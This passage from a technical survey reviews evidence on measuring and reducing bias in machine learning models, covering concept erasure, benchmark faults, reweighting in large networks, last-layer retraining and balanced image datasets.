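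In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier trained to detect the erased attribute had an area under the ROC curve of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, the area was 0.54 to 0.55 for a linear classifier and 0.86 to 0.90 for a small neural network. An auditor who tried only linear classifiers would conclude that almost no information about the attribute remained.

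Erasure can also remove information that the task needs. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays to examine the case of a hospital that wants to share embeddings for diagnosing collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had already been treated with a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A perfect diagnostic score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would average 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. After LEACE, any linear classifier's average score is the same for both groups, so no linear classifier can produce the perfect score.

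| Area under the ROC curve | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a collapsed lung (linear classifier) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis (best attack) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last column shows He and colleagues' own method, which removes only the differences between people with the same diagnosis. It hid the tubes about as well as LEACE and preserved much more information about the diagnosis. They prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, no erasure can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear information about the diagnosis. This result is closely related to the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds. The choice of method matters most when the association is strong. Across the face attributes, where most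 associations were weak, their method's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Metrics inside a model and errors in its applications

Researchers often measure bias inside a model and assume that applications built on it will be biased to a similar degree. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using Caliskan and colleagues' embedding association test as the internal metric. One application was coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), where a biased system makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. The other was hate speech detection, where a system may recognise attacks on one group more reliably than attacks on another.

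The researchers made some embeddings less biased and others more biased. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fitted a stereotype or sentences that contradicted it. Another moved words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together in the finished embedding. After each change, they measured the embedding's bias again, retrained the application and measured the gap in its performance between groups. If the embedding's bias score predicted bias in the application, the two measures would rise and fall together.

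"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared bias measured in word embeddings with bias in the systems that use them, and found no reliable correlation across hundreds of models. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings but none with fastText, which builds words from fragments that many words share. In English hate speech detection, one of the performance gaps was positively correlated with the embedding metric when the researchers edited the finished embeddings, but negatively correlated when they edited the training text. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

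Part of the problem may be that the metrics measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with an internal test built from the words in the application's own test. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. In coreference, even an embedding with an internal bias score of zero left an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

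In language models too, the choice of dataset can affect whether a metric tracks bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal metric that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal metric was measured on a different dataset, the correlation vanished, and the metric accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal metrics correlated strongly with bias in predicting professions and others correlated less strongly, but it compared only five models. Judging by its title, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about biased decisions.

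### Faults in stereotype benchmarks

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are well-known collections of sentences for testing language models for bias. Most items are pairs such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50 counts as neutral. Researchers still use both. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them with three other bias benchmarks to evaluate its debiasing method.

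In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues listed 22 pitfalls in bias benchmarks. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, say the pitfalls concern how the benchmarks define stereotypes, whether the paired sentences are consistent, and how well the items test what they are supposed to test. They also found many faulty items themselves. One item meant to test gender stereotypes compares a young grandfather with an old one, which tests for stereotypes about age. Another compares women with house burglars, and it is unclear what a model's preference for either sentence would show about bias against women.

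They corrected or deleted the faulty gender items, which reduced the two benchmarks from 462 pairs to 410. Then they scored four language models and 15 debiased versions of them on both. The rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.33 with the original items and 0.45 with the corrected ones, so a model that looked relatively fair on one often did not on the other.

The benchmarks also emphasised different stereotypes. Roles and behaviour made up 53.5% of the corrected pairs in CrowS-Pairs but only 22% in StereoSet. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar reweighted the pairs so that roles and behaviour, personality, attitudes, and physical characteristics counted equally. The correlation rose to 0.67, and some models' scores changed considerably.

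| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | StereoSet before | StereoSet after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.3 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 56.0 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned with counterfactual augmentation | 49.5 | 54.3 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| ALBERT-large | 50.3 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 61.0 |

Before the reweighting, counterfactual augmentation seemed to remove all of BERT-base's bias as measured by CrowS-Pairs, but hardly changed its StereoSet results. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that a low score on one benchmark does not prove that a model is fair.

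Balancing the categories did not make the benchmarks interchangeable. Even among pairs about roles and behaviour alone, the correlation was only 0.30 and not statistically significant. Giving the four categories equal weight is also a choice, and a company that uses a model to write job advertisements might reasonably care more about roles than about physical characteristics.

### Tests that treat every distinction as bias

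Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that many benchmarks use the wrong standard. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 count any difference in how a model treats groups as a fault. That standard makes sense for a loan decision, but not for a question about conscription in the United States, where the draft law applies only to men. An earlier version of Claude, Anthropic's chat model, wrongly said that military fitness requirements were the same for both sexes.

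Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative questions, whose answers depend on values. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed contained tests that fit neither category. Such a test might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" without specifying whether the answers should match employment statistics or an ideal of equality.

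Their own suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions. One legal question concerns a clothing store that bans headwear. The store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but American law generally requires it to accommodate religious dress such as a hijab.

Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction that a model answers correctly. A model that always answered "both the same" would score 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, but would get a perfect score on a benchmark that penalises every difference. A second metric, contextual awareness, penalises models for making distinctions where they should not. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that some debiasing methods, such as prompting a model to avoid bias, can make it worse at recognising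 real differences.

The normative half of the suite is open to dispute. For instance, its scoring treats wrongly calling a Muslim a terrorist as more harmful than wrongly calling an atheist one, because the first insult matches a stereotype. Someone who considers both equally harmful would score the answers differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. The legal questions, by contrast, can be checked against statutes and court decisions, though only American ones as they stood at the end of 2024.

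### How a score can improve without the bias falling

The simplest reason a bias score can mislead is that the benchmark samples few cases. The corrected version of CrowS-Pairs has 187 pairs about gender. A model with no overall preference for stereotypes should score 50, but chance alone could give it a score anywhere from about 43 to 57. A developer who tests several versions of a model and keeps the one closest to 50 may therefore report an improvement that is mostly luck. A small sample also misses whole kinds of bias, such as stereotypes about physical characteristics in a benchmark that is mainly about jobs.

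A score can also improve because developers optimise for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's bias by its component along the gender direction and then set that component to zero, so their metric had to fall regardless of what happened to the rest of the embedding. Raj and colleagues say that debiasing methods are typically tuned to a particular benchmark or social group, and that improvements often reflect changes in the model's output on that benchmark. On a benchmark whose ideal score is 50, a model that picks sentences at random also scores about 50, so damaging a model's language ability could make it look fairer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* cites a survey in which better bias scores sometimes came with changes in language-modelling ability, making the improvements hard to interpret.

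Finally, a metric may measure something other than the bias people care about. For example, if a legal assistant is meant to give accurate advice about discrimination, a test that rewards identical answers for every group measures uniformity rather than accuracy.

### The case for several imperfect metrics

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider the embedding association test useful for studying bias in human texts, but they recommend that developers test the application itself. For example, someone building a hate speech filter would compare how often it misses attacks on women and on men, and how often it wrongly deletes harmless posts about each. Developers could learn little from these figures about other uses of the same embedding, but the figures do measure harms that the filter could cause.

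Combining metrics makes it harder to improve a score without reducing the bias. Raj and colleagues compared methods on five bias benchmarks and also tested kinds of bias that their training examples had not covered. Bias of those kinds fell by up to 14.8 percentage points, which is hard to explain by tuning to one set of questions. They also tested whether the models could still solve reasoning problems, which helps show whether a model looks fair only because it has become worse at everything.

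Disagreement between metrics can also suggest where to look for bias. Suppose a company's CV-screening model gives the same score when a tester changes the applicant's name from male to female, but still rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The model may be relying on a proxy for gender, such as a career gap. Agreement between metrics, as in tests of convergent validity, is informative only if the metrics do not share a fault, such as relying on the same managers' judgements of who was qualified.

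## Experiments with reweighted training data

Kamiran and Calders weight the training examples so that group and label are independent. How much this changes the trained model depends largely on whether the model can fit every training example.

### Why weights work in simple models

Suppose a company hired three applicants and rejected four, and all seven look identical to a hiring model, so it has to make the same prediction for each. Ordinary training leads it to predict "rejected", which is wrong three times instead of four. If each hired applicant counts twice, predicting "rejected" gives a weighted error of six and predicting "hired" gives four, so the model predicts "hired". A simple model has to make some errors, and the weights influence which examples it gets wrong.

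A large neural network can often avoid this choice. If it is trained on the full text of the seven CVs, it can use small differences between them, such as an unusual phrase, to fit all seven labels. Reweighting then has no errors to shift from one group to another.

### Why the effect fades in large networks

Take just two applicants, one rejected with a test score of 3 and one hired with a score of 7. The model has two parameters, a cut-off c and a steepness s, which controls how confident its predictions are. Any cut-off between 3 and 7 classifies both applicants correctly. If the hired applicant has a weight of w and the loss shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, the total is:

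loss = w × e^(−s(7 − c)) + e^(−s(c − 3))

For a given steepness, the cut-off with the lowest loss is:

c = 5 − ln(w) / (2s)

With a weight of 1, the cut-off is 5, halfway between the two examples. When the curve's steepness, s, is 1, a weight of 10 lowers the cut-off to 3.85, so the model accepts more people. But training continues to increase s, because a steeper curve always lowers the loss once both predictions are right. The cut-off rises back to 4.88 when s reaches 10 and to 4.99 when it reaches 100.

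With more features, the equivalent of the halfway point is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Theorists had proved that simple linear networks approach this boundary. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether example weights also lose their effect in the more complex networks used in practice.

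In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 photographs of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on about 82% of the test photographs, roughly as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%). Giving 5% of the training photographs the wrong label made no difference, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

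Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog photographs from the training data, the networks assigned more test photographs to the other class, and reweighting did not correct this. One type of network remained sensitive to weights after 1,000 passes through the training data, apparently because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

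The effect of example weights can also fade slowly. In an experiment that trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to lose their influence, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. Weights may therefore still matter in a model trained in the usual way, but how much depends on when training stops.

### Model size and memorised exceptions

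Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how model size affects reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which very few of the men are blond. A model can therefore do well on average by using gender as a shortcut. The researchers weighted the photographs so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally.

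Error rates were highest for photographs of blond men. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test photographs in its worst group. Large networks misclassified more than 60%, even though they made no errors on the training photographs and had higher average accuracy than small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. To fit every training photograph, a network could use gender as a shortcut and memorise the few blond men. Or it could rely on the hair itself and memorise every photograph in which the hair is hard to judge, perhaps because of the lighting. If there are many such photographs, the shortcut requires less memorising, and training tends to produce the solution that requires the least. They proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. When exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, a large enough model misclassifies at least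 two thirds of the group it does worst on, while a small reweighted one can misclassify less than a quarter.

This also explains why dropping examples works better than reweighting them. With fewer ordinary cases, a network that doesn't use the shortcut has less to memorise. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same average as the small reweighted network.

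### A proof for a wider class of methods

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary training. The argument is simplest for a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and uses squared error as its loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's features to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the parameters still move only by combinations of the same examples. If no example is a combination of the others, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every label. Any weighting that leads to a perfect fit therefore produces the same model as ordinary training.

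Zhai and colleagues trained models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, reweighting with fixed weights and reweighting with changing weights all produced the same model. They also proved that very wide neural networks trained with squared error behave in nearly the same way.

The proofs assume that training continues until the model fits its data almost perfectly. A model that goes through its data only once may never fit it that closely. The results are also several years old, and the experiments used image classifiers and BERT, which are very small by current standards.

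### Restoring the effect of weights

The two-applicant example suggests that keeping the steepness from growing would help. Developers can do this with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, or with early stopping, which ends training before the model fits all the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect. They found no such benefit from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the size of the parameters.

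The effect of a weight therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. In the example, a weight of 10 moves the cut-off by 1.15 if the penalty holds the steepness at 1, but by only 0.23 if the penalty holds it at 5. Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer should choose a penalty that gives the weights their intended effect, but they do not have an answer.

The gains from reweighting can still be large. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) studied group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The method failed in large networks without regularisation, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. With early stopping or an unusually strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Zhai and colleagues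 prove that a penalty can make a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They also cite tests on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) change the margin instead of the weight. In the two-applicant example, this means multiplying the hired applicant's distance from the cut-off by a factor such as 0.5 inside the exponent. As the steepness grows, the cut-off approaches 4.33 instead of 5, leaving the hired applicant twice as far from it as the rejected one. In a test with ten kinds of images, five of them a hundred times rarer than the others, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.5% under ordinary training to 57.2%. Average accuracy also rose, from 67.5% to 76.7%, because the test set contained equal numbers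 of each kind. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024), a theoretical study of linear models, found that larger adjustments of this kind help the worst group but reduce average accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

In an image classification network, the earlier layers extract features and the last layer combines them into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on a shortcut has failed to learn the relevant features or has learned them but gives them too little weight. They used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water.

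| Share of training images in which bird and background match | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, background removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background could classify birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers and retrain only the last one, using a small set of new examples with equal numbers from each group, so no reweighting is needed. The retraining takes minutes, and the method matched or beat more complicated ones on standard tests.

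Retraining the last layer depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features, and sometimes they have not. In one artificial test, a very simple shortcut predicted the label perfectly while the relevant feature was hard to learn, and retraining could not recover that feature well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

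### Simple balancing compared with more complex methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares reweighting examples and dropping them with more elaborate methods on two image collections and two text collections, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. In CivilComments, it identifies toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

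| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by group and label | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Dropping examples until groups are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Reweighting succeeded here partly because Idrissi and colleagues chose when to stop training, along with other settings, by checking worst-group accuracy on separate data. When they used average accuracy instead, the reweighted models' average in the last column fell by 17.2 points, to about 61%. Dropping examples lost 10.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying dropping first because it is less sensitive to this choice, faster, and stable during long training. With either method, developers need to know which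 group each example belongs to, at least in the data they use to choose a model.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

The experiments so far corrected one or two known associations. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to correct thousands. They use "bias" to mean a correlation between a word and a label, not a social prejudice. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and 13 have another label. A model could therefore guess "contradiction" whenever it sees the word, without comparing the sentences.

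They searched for weights that would make every label equally common among the examples containing any given word. Each dataset had between 3,770 and 6,854 words, so the weights could satisfy this only approximately. MNLI is another name for MultiNLI. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. Imbalance in the table is the average difference between a label's share of the examples containing a given word, or pair of adjacent words, and its share of the whole dataset.

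| | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Word imbalance fell in three datasets but rose in MNLI, which already had little, so Serrano and colleagues continued with the other three. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, three times on each original dataset and three times on its reweighted version. Then they compared the models' accuracy on test examples that pair a word with its usual label, such as "nobody" with "contradiction", to their accuracy on examples that pair a word with an unusual label. A model that relies on individual words should do better on the first set. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed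 if the model's errors fell on the two sets at random.

For SNLI, the p-values rose from about 10⁻²³ or less to about 10⁻¹⁴ after reweighting. For QQP, they rose from at most about 10⁻¹⁷ to between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reweighted p-values for both datasets are still very strong evidence of word bias. The evidence for QNLI was mixed before reweighting and disappeared afterwards, with p-values between 0.26 and 0.76.

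To check whether the remaining bias came from RoBERTa's original training text, they also trained an older type of network from scratch. They found strong evidence of bias in it on all three datasets, with or without reweighting. On QQP, reweighting strengthened the evidence, lowering the p-value from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶².

These p-values show how strong the evidence of a gap is, not how large the gap is. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on usual examples and 89% accurate on unusual ones. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the p-value would be about 0.2. With 100,000 of each, it would be about 10⁻¹³, although the gap is the same.

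Causes other than word bias may also explain some of the gap. The people who wrote SNLI's sentence pairs started from photo captions, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so a caption usually neither confirms nor contradicts a sentence containing "favorite". Serrano and colleagues suggest that the few exceptions may be poor examples, and a model could do worse on them simply because they are odd.

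Another explanation is a lack of variety. To balance "nobody" exactly, each of the 13 unusual examples would have to count about 364 times as much as a usual one. The training data would still contain only 13 unusual sentence pairs, which a large network can easily memorise.

The rise in word-pair imbalance offers a further explanation. Suppose four examples contain "old man", two labelled "contradiction" and two "entailment" (meaning that one sentence follows from the other). Four more contain only "old" and four only "man", each set with three contradictions and one entailment. Each word then appears with five contradictions and three entailments. Doubling the weight of the two "old man" entailments balances both words at five to five, but the pair now has two contradictions to four entailments. Other weights would balance the words without disturbing the pair, but a program that checks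 only single words won't necessarily choose them. Similarly, a model can pass separate audits by sex and age but fail for young men.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that reweighting existing examples may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. Their results support this for word-label correlations in short English texts, with QNLI a partial exception, but they tested only one way of choosing the weights. A developer concerned about a few group attributes has far fewer correlations to balance than they did.

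### Corrections that fail on new data

A correction can also work on the training data but fail on new data, even in models much simpler than large networks. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) ran nine experiments on data about subjects such as income, loans and reoffending. In each, they applied three corrections: Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, a method that flips some predictions to achieve equalized odds, and a more general version of that method. They repeated each experiment on 100 different splits of the data into training and test sets.

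In nearly all the experiments, the results varied widely from one division of the data to the next, and the corrected model was often less fair on new data than the original model. In four experiments, none of the corrections achieved full fairness. Reweighting may have performed poorly partly because its weights are designed to produce statistical parity, which none of the nine experiments used as its measure of fairness. But the general flipping method targeted the metric used in each experiment and was also unreliable.

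Agrawal and colleagues trace the variation to small groups. They prove that the uncertainty a fairness constraint adds is inversely proportional to a group's share of the data. Suppose a model's actual false positive rate is 20% in each of two groups. The measured rate will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points if it is based on 2,000 people without the outcome, and by about 5.7 if it is based on 50. A developer who adjusts the model until the measured rates match may create a real difference between the groups while trying to remove one that was due to chance.

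They therefore suggest partial correction, such as setting each weight between 1 and its full value. In the earlier hiring example, hired women had a weight of 1.6, so half-strength reweighting would give them 1.3. Partial correction produced fairer models on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, so it is worth testing but is not a general rule.

Neural networks can be unreliable in the same way. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) describes a test on artificial data with a strong initial bias. After a correction that removed parts of the network, the difference in selection rates averaged only 0.01 across training runs, but its standard deviation was 0.13. The models were nearly fair on average, but individual models could differ by 13 percentage points in either direction.

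### A 2026 comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

Some of the apparent benefit of fairness methods comes from comparing them with a weak baseline. On the Waterbirds dataset, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% in an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, but 85.5% in one by Idrissi and colleagues, who had tuned it for the worst group. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), Tan, Hu and Zhang tuned ordinary training and more than ten other methods separately on each of seven image datasets. They looked for methods that narrow the gap between groups without making any group worse off.

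The table gives accuracy for the worse-off group, or the area under the ROC curve (times 100) for the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. RandAugment is a general technique that randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours.

| Task and groups | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | RandAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
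| CelebA: wavy hair, by gender | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| UTKFace: gender, by race | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| FairFace: ethnicity, by gender | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Facet: visible face, by gender | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000: skin cancer, by age | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k: skin cancer, by skin tone | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
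| Waterbirds: bird type, by background | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 84.5 |

In the 2026 benchmark, most specialised methods did not clearly beat ordinary training, and none did best on every dataset. This does not contradict Idrissi and colleagues, because the benchmark groups people by attribute alone. In CelebA, its worse-off group is either all the men or all the women, which can hide poor results for a small subgroup, such as men with a particular kind of hair.

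The verdict also depends on refusing to trade accuracy for fairness. On CelebA, one method that directly penalises gaps between groups raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, where 100 means equal error rates. Average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%, a loss some developers would accept for that gain in fairness.

RandAugment was the most dependable method. In all seven datasets, both groups did at least as well as under ordinary training. But the accuracy gap between them widened slightly in five of the seven, because the better-off group gained more. Whether this is fairer depends on whether fairness means equal accuracy or the best result for the worse-off group.

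Resampling and last-layer retraining did best on Waterbirds, where they raised the equalized-odds score from 66.5 to 90.9 and 97.8, respectively. On CelebA, neither changed the score by more than about 0.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that a link between birds and backgrounds is easier to break than the subtler differences between social groups, and warn that tests on Waterbirds may exaggerate how well a method works on people.

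## Experiments with balanced datasets, mainly of images

Unlike reweighting, collecting new examples gives a network more variety to learn from. This should help most when the main problem is that a group hardly appears in the data.

### Under-representation in face analysis

Face analysis is the best-known case. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, is by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* reported that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female misclassified up to 34.7% of women with dark skin, according to *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since built more balanced collections, such as FairFace, which has about 108,000 photographs divided almost equally among seven racial groups.

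Dong and colleagues started with a gender classifier trained on 47,000 photographs of men and women in nearly equal numbers. They tested it on 2,504 faces from All-Age-Faces, a collection of mostly East Asian faces, and then trained it further on other data.

| Further training | Men classified correctly | Women classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| FairFace | 95.4% | 79.7% |
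| All-Age-Faces mixed with the original collection | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| FairFace, then the mixture | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The original classifier mistook more than half of the women for men, even though it was trained on equal numbers of each. Training on racially balanced photographs cut the gap between men and women from 49 percentage points to 16, with little loss of accuracy for men. The gap closed only after training on faces from the same collection as the test photographs. Some of that improvement may come from similarities between the photographs, such as lighting, and might not carry over to East Asian faces from other collections.

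Dong and colleagues also tried balancing FairFace without using its gender labels. The classifier guessed the gender of each face and then learned from its own confident guesses. When they kept equal numbers of "male" and "female" guesses, accuracy was 82.4% for men and 77.3% for women. The gap fell to five points, but about a third of the reduction came from more mistakes about men.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. Suppose a collection has 25 photographs of nurses, all women, and 75 of other workers, 25 of them women, so half the people are women. If a developer duplicates photographs of nurses until there are 75, the collection has as many nurses as other workers, but two thirds of the people are now women.

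### Leakage and amplification

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested what happens when every label is equally common for men and women. They used the image collections COCO, whose labels name the objects in a photograph, and imSitu, whose labels name activities such as cooking.

Their measure, leakage, is how often a program called an attacker can guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman without having the photograph. For dataset leakage, the attacker has only the labels that people gave the image. For example, plates appear more often with women in COCO, so the label "plate" is a clue. For model leakage, the attacker has only the output of a model that predicts those labels. The attackers are tested on equal numbers of photographs of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

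Models make mistakes, and random mistakes would hide some of the clues. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and compared the two:

amplification = model leakage − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

The standard here is that a model should reveal no more about gender than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy.

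| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Leakage from the model | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, yet the models' predictions still revealed gender, and amplification rose slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many things in photographs that nobody has labelled. Suppose men and women appear equally often in photographs of cooking, and children often appear in them too. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the collection as a whole, the model will predict "cooking" more often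 for women. COCO's annotators labelled only 80 kinds of object, so a developer cannot balance the rest by counting labels.

The amplification figures may be somewhat too high because the attacker on the model had numerical scores, while the attacker on the labels had only a yes or no for each label. A score can distinguish a clear case of cooking from a doubtful one, so it may carry more information about gender even if the model doesn't amplify the bias in the labels. In COCO, balancing did reduce total leakage from the model by seven points. But it left only 6,156 of the 22,826 training photographs, and the model's predictions became much less accurate.

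Later work supports the explanation about unlabelled features. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish photographs of men from those of women after hiding parts of the image. With a rectangle covering the whole person, the area under the ROC curve was still 0.71 in COCO. A classifier given only each photograph's average red, green and blue values scored 0.58, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. Occlusion experiments on gender-balanced versions of the data gave similar results. Meister and colleagues stress that such a cue does not by itself make a model less accurate for one gender.

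Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network predicts gender from the model's internal features and training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. On the original data, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points in COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 in imSitu, with only a small loss of accuracy. Adding balanced data lowered it further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points respectively, but the smaller dataset reduced accuracy. Meister and colleagues found that about 77% of the information this kind of method removes comes from the scene rather than the person. They therefore doubt that developers can remove gender from images without also removing information a model needs to recognise objects.

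### Causal conditions for balancing

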